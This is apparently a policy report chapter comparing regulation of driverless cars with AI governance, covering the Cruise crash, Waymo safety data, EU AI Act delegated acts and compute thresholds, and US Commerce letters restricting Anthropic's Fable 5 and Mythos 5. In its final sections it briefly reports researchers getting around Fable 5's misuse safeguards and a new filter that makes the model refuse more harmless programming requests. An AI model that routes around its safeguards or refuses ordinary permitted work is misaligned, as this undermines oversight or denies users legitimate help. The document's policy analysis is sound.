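On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to the kerb. She survived with severe injuries.

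Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video to several regulators, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept some of them from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

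The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, effective immediately. It said that the cars were a danger to the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a human driver. It soon stopped driverless operations throughout the United States and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November.

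The next year, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The total, about $2.1 million, was trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing commercial reasons that included the cost and growing competition, but Cruise had been unable to compete for much of the previous year.

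Because permits are individual, California could stop one company while its rival, Waymo, continued to operate. The DMV also used a mild measure before a severe one. But it took three weeks to suspend the permits, because it relied on the company to tell it what had happened. British law addresses this problem by making it an offence for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. An AI regulator would depend on developers even more, since passers-by can film a car accident but not a model's behaviour on a company's servers.

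### California's rules since Cruise

The Cruise case showed that the DMV had few options between asking a company to cut its fleet and taking away its permits. In April 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would let it impose narrower restrictions, for example on fleet size, speed, area or weather. For ordinary cars, the draft would also require a company to complete at least 50,000 test miles at each stage before moving to the next.

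A state law has dealt with some of the complaints from police and fire crews. Police officers used to have trouble ticketing driverless cars because there was no driver to receive the ticket. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. Emergency services can also temporarily restrict where the cars may operate by sending a company an electronic message marking out an area. The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

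### Federal exemptions

American states regulate driving, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without NHTSA approving them in advance. Many of these standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to leave out the mirrors or the steering wheel may need an exemption. NHTSA can grant one, with conditions, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year.

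The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted its first exemption from federal vehicle safety standards for an automated vehicle in February 2020, to the delivery company Nuro. Nuro's R2 is a small electric van with no room for people and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. The exemption let Nuro build up to 5,000 R2s over two years without mirrors, an ordinary windscreen or a rear-view display. In return, Nuro had to report regularly on how the vans operated, including their driving software, and inform the communities where it planned to use them. No federal standard governed driving software, but these conditions gave NHTSA a way to supervise it.

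Attaching conditions to exemptions is useful, but it reaches only companies that need an exemption from federal safety standards. Waymo fitted its equipment to ordinary cars that already met those standards, so NHTSA had no comparable opportunity to attach conditions to Waymo's vehicles, however many the company put on the road.

The process can also be slow. General Motors applied in February 2022 for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise vehicle without a steering wheel, and still had no decision when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024. In 2025 NHTSA promised to decide such applications in months and opened another programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to American-built ones. That August it used the programme to exempt Zoox, an Amazon company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. This exemption covers only demonstrations, so Zoox needed another before it could run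 a commercial service. NHTSA also closed an investigation into Zoox's earlier claim that the vehicle already met the standards, and Zoox agreed to withdraw the claim.

### What staged permits have achieved

The best published safety figures are Waymo's. In a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance on similar roads. The study covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

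These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But the study couldn't show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about 0.7 deaths over Waymo's 56.7 million miles. In a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The 50,000 miles in California's draft rules are enough to detect only serious problems.

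An average safety record can also hide a specific failure. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars in Austin had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. A regulator with powers like those in the British Act could have kept the cars away from school routes at certain hours until Waymo fixed the problem, without losing the benefit of safer driving elsewhere.

The figures are better evidence about Waymo than about permits. Many of its miles were in Arizona, which required far less of companies than California did, and its cars did well there too. Cruise held much the same permits as Waymo, so passing through the stages did not guarantee a good safety record. The stages did limit the number of people exposed to each company's mistakes while evidence came in, but the size of that benefit is hard to measure.

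British officials also can't assume that the results will hold in Britain. The London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that studies in American cities apply to London's complex roads. It also heard evidence from Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's transport director when driverless services began there, who questioned the companies' safety claims. The self-driving test can help address this doubt because it requires officials to judge a vehicle by the places where it will drive.

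An AI developer could accept limits of this kind on who may use a model, which tools it controls and how many copies run at once. Limits on the subject of a conversation would be much harder to enforce. A car's software can check its position against a map, but a model often has no way to determine whether a user asking about a company's network defends it or plans to attack it.

### The cost of dividing the power

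In California, the utilities commission greatly expanded Cruise's permission eight days before the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. The fire engine collision happened in between, so the agencies did not simply contradict each other. But fire crews had been complaining for months, and the commission left most questions of vehicle safety to the DMV, so each agency could treat part of the problem as the other's job. After the October crash, Cruise had to brief several regulators separately, and they formed different ideas of what had happened.

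Dividing authority among agencies also has an advantage. The DMV found out about the dragging because another agency knew about it, and a single regulator would have had no such source. If one agency is too close to the industry, another may be less so.

The British Act tries to stop local vetoes from causing indefinite delays, the problem Ligado faced when it needed cooperation from federal agencies. A local authority has six weeks to answer a request for consent. If it doesn't respond, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. But the six weeks start only when officials make a formal request, and the government's guidance urges companies to talk to local authorities well before they apply and warns of delays if they don't. Much of the waiting can therefore happen before the six weeks begin. An authority that is unsure also has a reason to refuse before the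 deadline, since silence would count as consent.

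## Updating general rules instead: delegated acts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act relies mainly on general duties for whole categories of AI, and it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, adjust parts of them through delegated acts. A delegated act needs no new statute, so it can be quicker than legislation, but it changes the rule for every company the rule covers, whereas a British minister can write a condition for one company's cars without a vote in Parliament. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the AI Act as "easy and quick to adapt" and lists delegated acts as one way to adapt it. The Commission has hardly used them so far.

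### What the EU treaty allows

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a statute to give the Commission power to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of that statute. The statute must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. A delegated act must also have general application, so the Commission could not use one to impose a duty on a single named developer.

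The treaty does not say which elements are essential. In a 2012 case about patrols at sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule is essential if making it requires political choices, such as weighing conflicting interests. Only the EU's legislature can make or change such a rule. The legislature consists of the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

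Article 290 gives the legislature two ways to control the Commission, and the AI Act uses both. According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, the original powers last five years from 1 August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke a power at any time, although delegated acts already in force remain valid.

The other control applies to each act separately. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts an act, and then send the act to Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

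Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so abstentions and absences in effect help the act to pass. The Council needs a qualified majority to object. Neither can amend the text, so Parliament must accept or block the whole act even if it dislikes only part of it.

### What the Commission can change

The AI Act contains delegated powers of very different importance. The table includes two that the legislature added in July 2026.

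| Article | What a delegated act can change |
|---|---|
| 2(13), new | Which duties to relax for AI in regulated products, if product law already gives equivalent protection |
| 6(6) and 6(7) | The conditions that exempt a system on the high-risk list |
| 7(1) and 7(3) | The high-risk list itself, within eight fixed areas |
| 11(3) | The technical documentation for high-risk systems |
| 30(2), new | The categories of AI that official assessment bodies apply to assess |
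| 43(5) and 43(6) | How companies prove that a system conforms, and which systems need an outside assessor |
| 47(5) | The contents of a company's declaration of conformity |
| 51(3) | The compute threshold and other benchmarks for "systemic-risk" models |
| 52(4) | The criteria for designating a systemic-risk model individually |
| 53(5) and 53(6) | How developers of general-purpose models measure things such as energy use, and what they document |

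The high-risk list covers uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of these areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. It could add a new way of testing pupils with AI, but probably not companion chatbots, which fit none of the areas.

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. One condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 6 AI Act* shows that the Commission may add or modify a condition if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that the rules cover systems that pose no significant risk. The Commission must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. None of these changes may reduce the Act's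 overall level of protection, and the Commission cannot change the rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people.

### What still needs a statute

The Commission cannot use a delegated act to ban a new practice, raise the maximum fines, postpone the high-risk rules or create an entirely new area of high-risk AI. It also cannot rewrite the main duties of the companies that develop the most capable models. The EU had to pass a statute to make several changes of this kind in 2026.

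The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material if their providers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The statute also postponed the rules for the high-risk list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

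The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council will have two months to object to those acts, or four if either asks for an extension. The Commission lost some of its powers to make implementing acts, which set uniform ways of applying a law without amending it. For example, it can no longer impose a single template for the plans that companies use to monitor high-risk systems after release, and must publish a voluntary one instead.

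### Taking the compute threshold through a change

The European Commission can use a delegated act to change the AI Act's compute threshold, for example. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

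A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Another trillion tokens would take it over, though users might not notice any difference.

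To raise the threshold to 10²⁶, the Commission would need to go through the steps below. Only the objection period has a length fixed by law. The other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Collect evidence, discuss it with member states and agree on a new number | 3 to 12 months |
| Draft the act, consult national experts and invite public comments, usually for four weeks | 2 to 4 months |
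| Translate the act and formally adopt it | 1 to 2 months |
| Wait for Parliament and the Council | 3 months, or 6 if either asks for more time |
| Publish the act and bring it into force | Up to a month |

The whole process would take between nine months and two years, or a little less if Parliament and the Council both agreed early not to object. The formal steps after the Commission decides could be completed in about six months.

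The new threshold would also go out of date. If the compute used to train the largest models grew fourfold each year, it would outgrow a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months. If changing the threshold took a year, more than half of that time would pass before the change took effect.

The Commission has spent a long time on the first step. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. That year the Commission's research centre published an outside study of the subject, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

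In February 2026, an internal list included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models and the method for estimating energy use (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). Two months later, it still had not committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

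The delay may reflect a real difficulty as well as slow administration. According to a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in 2025, many models were probably passing the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier abilities with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold, but the second is a reason to lower it. The proposed solution was to adjust the number over time and add direct measures of what a model can do, which Article 51 allows. But direct measures are harder to agree on than a count of calculations.

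### What the record shows about speed

No delegated act under the AI Act appears to have entered into force by December 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, mentions only one amendment to the Act, the Omnibus. A delegated act that the Commission adopted in the autumn could still be in its three-month objection period.

The European Commission has been more active with implementing acts than with delegated acts. For example, it adopted detailed procedures for evaluating general-purpose models and for proceedings that may end in fines. These procedures help it enforce existing duties, but they do not change the list of high-risk uses or the compute threshold.

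The EU amended the statute faster. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 and the EU published it on 24 July 2026. It came into force three days later. The process took eight months, about half the time between the reported plan to brief member states on the threshold and the end of 2026.

The legislature had an unusually good reason to hurry. Without the Omnibus, high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus came into force, and companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. Postponing duties is also usually easier to agree on than creating them. The original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that even the Omnibus was mostly cosmetic and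 that the EU had only gained time. That criticism is fair for the postponements, but the Omnibus also created new bans, which companies must now obey.

The comparison suggests that the deadline mattered more than the type of legal instrument. If a law sets no date for a delegated act, the Commission can choose when to adopt it. The Omnibus therefore sets dates for two of the Commission's new tasks. The Commission must say by 2 August 2027 which duties it will relax for AI in regulated products, and the machinery rules must apply a year later.

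Deadlines help only if the bodies responsible can meet them. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce technical standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management. The AI Act left such details to standards so that it could stay flexible, but the delay in producing them helped force a change to the Act itself.

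### Decisions about one model

The AI Act also lets officials make decisions about individual models and systems. These decisions differ a lot in how much officials can tailor the terms and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the compute threshold or it knows that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer bears the burden of proof, and that the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its abilities. If the argument fails, the Commission treats the model as having posed systemic risk since it first met the legal conditions, so making the argument does not postpone the developer's duties.

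The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider factors such as the model's abilities, number of users and training data. A developer can ask for a new assessment after six months. Designation is binding and places the model under the same duties as every other systemic-risk model, without adding individual conditions. A gangmaster's licence also starts with standard conditions, but inspectors can then add their own.

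Article 93 is closer to an individual condition. It lets the Commission ask a developer to take measures to comply with the Act, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. These powers began on 2 August 2026.

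The Commission may struggle to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The new procedures let the Commission bring in independent experts, which should help, but its staff must still choose the experts, understand their findings and defend the decision against a developer's lawyers.

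The Omnibus added another route for AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, and the Commission's AI Office can make them binding. Breaking them can cost the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the breach continues. The office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the facts change materially.

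Commitments of this kind look much like licence conditions. They bind one company and can fit its product closely, and the office can revisit them after something unexpected happens, even if the company has behaved well. The office must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision. However, a commitment comes only after officials suspect a breach, whereas a licence condition applies before release. The company also writes the first draft, so it can offer the terms it finds easiest to meet.

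### Exceptions, sandboxes and real-world tests

The Act's nearest equivalent to an individual permit is the derogation in Article 46. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting public security or people's lives, a national authority can let a company sell or use a particular high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. The permission lasts only while the assessment continues, and other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. The system must still meet the Act's safety requirements. These start to apply in December 2027, so the derogation will have little practical use before then.

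Articles 57 and 58 cover regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The company and the authority agree on a plan for each project. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined under the AI Act for infringements during the test. It still has to compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can stop the test if nobody can reduce a serious risk.

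The plan is binding mainly because the company wants that protection from fines. Article 59, which allows some sandbox projects to reuse personal data collected for another purpose, is much stricter. The project must serve a substantial public interest, such as health or energy, and the Act itself lists safeguards that an authority cannot agree to drop in a sandbox plan.

Article 60 also lets companies test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. They must submit a plan to a national authority and get its approval. In countries whose law permits it, 30 days of silence count as approval, so a test could go ahead because an overworked authority had not reviewed the plan. A test normally lasts up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. The participants generally have to consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.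 The authority can order changes to a test or end it.

The Omnibus extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. For cars, aircraft and machinery, it lets each member state write its own framework for real-world tests. This gives national officials more freedom to fit tests to local conditions, but a company could face different terms for the same product in neighbouring countries.

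Results from these tests could help the Commission decide when to change the general rules. If ten sandboxes found the same required documentation useless, the Commission could remove that requirement for everyone by delegated act. But Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn in *MARLA* (2026) that sandbox results do not automatically lead to changes in the rules. They cite a review of ten years of sandboxes in finance, which found little evidence that benefits to participating firms had improved regulation more broadly. The group, which includes an AI Office official, recommends that authorities set objectives in advance, keep negative results and report in comparable formats.

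### California's yearly review

Only the legislature can change the definitions in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of frontier models. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report on these definitions and recommend whether lawmakers should update them. The failed bill SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027.

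If lawmakers accepted a recommendation from the first report and passed a bill in 2027, the new definition would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, about a year after the report. That is slower than the EU's formal steps but comparable to the whole process of making a delegated act. Lawmakers could bring the definition into force at once with a two-thirds majority.

The EU can change its rules faster than California can, but California has a better schedule for reviewing them. The AI Act requires a yearly review of the high-risk list and the bans, but Article 51 sets no date for reviewing the compute threshold. If Article 51 required a public recommendation every January, the Commission could still keep the threshold unchanged, but it would have to explain why.

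### Equal treatment and coarse categories

The strongest reason to prefer delegated acts is that, like general permits, they set the same terms for every competitor. An elected parliament can also block a delegated act, and a single act can cover thousands of companies. In the loss model above, delegated acts shorten the time between revisions, so a regulator that adopted one every year would remove much of the advantage of case-by-case decisions.

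However, general rules do not prevent lobbying. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to benefit their own companies, even though the change would apply to all companies. But rivals and journalists can see the result of lobbying more easily in a published threshold than in the conditions of an individual licence.

Parliament's scrutiny is also weaker than its veto power suggests. A delegated act takes effect if Parliament does nothing, and members have to judge technical annexes in a few months alongside their other work. They do get some warning before that period starts, because the Commission must send Parliament and the Council all preparatory documents at the same time as it sends them to national experts, and staff from both institutions can attend the experts' meetings. But a threat to object can change a draft only if enough members are paying attention.

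The more serious weakness for frontier AI is that rules for a whole category of models cannot address a problem specific to one model. If a developer discovers after release that its model can reliably break into a particular type of industrial control system, lowering the compute threshold would not help, since the model is probably above it already. A new documentation rule would burden every developer and arrive months later. The Commission would need to use Article 93 to ask that developer to block the ability or restrict access to it.

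For the most capable models, the Act therefore uses a general threshold to decide most cases and individual decisions to correct it. These decisions can exempt a low-risk model above the threshold from the extra duties, or impose those duties on a dangerous model below it. This makes an outdated threshold less harmful, but it also shifts work from the legislature to the evaluation unit. If forty developers argued that their models deserved an exception, a unit of 36 people would have more cases than staff.

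## Case-by-case control of AI model releases in the United States and China

The United States had no federal equivalent of the AI Act in 2026, so its government began with decisions about individual companies, most of them private. China has combined general standards with a review of each service since 2023.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. When it wanted to add about 70 companies, the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials had no formal procedure for objecting at that point.

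President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government's access comes before the release to those partners, so the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days.

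Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Section 5 also states that the order gives nobody a right to enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials took longer than 30 days.

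An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it for fear of slowing innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, notes that the order has no provision for tests that are unfinished after 30 days, or for disagreements between officials and the developer about a fix.

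### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary.

The letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model anywhere or giving access to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That term covered many of Anthropic's own staff and any foreigner in the United States who was not a permanent resident. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in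 that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would usually need. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

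The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models but did not give the evidence, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and had approved it.

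*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Anthropic's side alongside the government's, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the flaw was serious, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, but the company refused. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also said that the administration had first asked for a pause, but added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

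If the problem was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could end the restriction by closing it, but it could do little except wait if the problem was the state of the government's computers. The letter applied "until further notice". On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their questions included what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

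Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement more easily than it could have granted Anthropic a licence.

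### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce cited its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

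A deeper difficulty is that people who use a hosted model send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers, but never receive the model's weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

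The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best reply, which is that access might let a rival extract the technology through distillation, by asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But ordinary software already raises a similar problem. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls Commerce's authority plausible. The model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help somebody build a cyberweapon. That theory supports a restriction on dangerous answers much better than a ban on all foreign use.

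Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which removed the immediate need for a court to decide. Future challenges will also be harder because the U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the 2018 Act from ordinary administrative procedure law, including its chapter on judicial review. A company can still argue that an agency violated the Constitution or acted outside its statute, but it can't use the usual argument that a decision was arbitrary.

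### How the models came back

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court. Its staff met officials almost daily, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. This one allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to its own foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. The annex named more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline.

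Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again before Fable 5. This makes some sense, because Commerce could name everyone allowed to use Mythos 5, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5. Whether the restriction on Fable 5 was worthwhile depended on how well its safeguards worked, which was the point in dispute.

A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick recorded three commitments that Anthropic made in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

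Anthropic published a longer list of commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give officials early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised to share information quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry. It had already trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

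Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that tests models, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. Kessler named CAISI when the committee asked who in Commerce assesses such risks. If its researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why Commerce thought it needed a worldwide restriction. Perhaps CAISI changed its view, or other officials were less willing to accept the remaining risk. Outsiders can't tell without the government's evaluation.

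### The letters as licence conditions

Most public knowledge of the letters comes from copies that journalists and lawyers obtained. The table sets out their terms as a licence would.

| | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Get a licence before giving any foreign person either model | The same, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations and for Anthropic's own staff | Manage security risks, cooperate on standards and releases, report malicious activity |
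| Deadline | About 90 minutes | None reported | None reported |
| How the terms could change | "Until further notice" | Lutnick could change the list at any time, and the scope if circumstances changed | Commerce could require a licence again |
| Sanction | Criminal and civil penalties | The same for exports still restricted | A new licence requirement |
| Not published | The evidence, and the criteria for granting a licence | The list, and how officials chose it | The detailed commitments, and what would break them |

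The 12 June letter imposed a precise duty and carried a severe sanction, but it was badly matched to what the company could do. Commerce would have learned from an ordinary licence application that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. It could then have asked for a measure the company could carry out in an evening, such as suspending certain uses or accounts. Instead, it acted without an application and in effect ordered a worldwide shutdown, whether or not it meant to.

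The 26 June terms were narrower, and easier to check because an inspector could compare Anthropic's customer records with the annex. But the power to change the list "at any time", quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, gave the listed organisations little assurance of continued access. A hospital that used Mythos 5 to find security flaws in its network might lose access without having done anything wrong. The FCC and Ofcom, by contrast, must give a radio licence holder their reasons and a chance to respond.

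The 30 June commitments are the strangest conditions of the three because they outlasted the licence requirement. Anthropic no longer needs a licence but still has duties that cover future models, and Commerce can penalise a breach by requiring a licence again. According to Spencer Fane, Commerce reserved this right "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter set out no criteria for either event and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Because a change in circumstances is enough, Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose access to its foreign customers.

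The arrangement resembles the commitments that the EU's AI Office can make binding on a company under investigation. But the AI Office must publish the main content of those commitments, while Anthropic's customers and rivals know only the outline of the American terms.

Commerce acted three days after release and reversed itself 18 days later, whereas the European Commission has spent more than a year considering one number in the AI Act. A Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked "diligently" for two weeks to protect both security and American leadership in AI. Commerce was fast partly because it skipped steps that other regulators must take, such as consulting other departments and explaining their decisions, and partly because Anthropic was willing to negotiate. A company that fought the order might have waited for months.

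### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 during the dispute. The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Unlike the Anthropic letter, the request had no legal force of its own, and it came before release, so no customers lost a service they were using.

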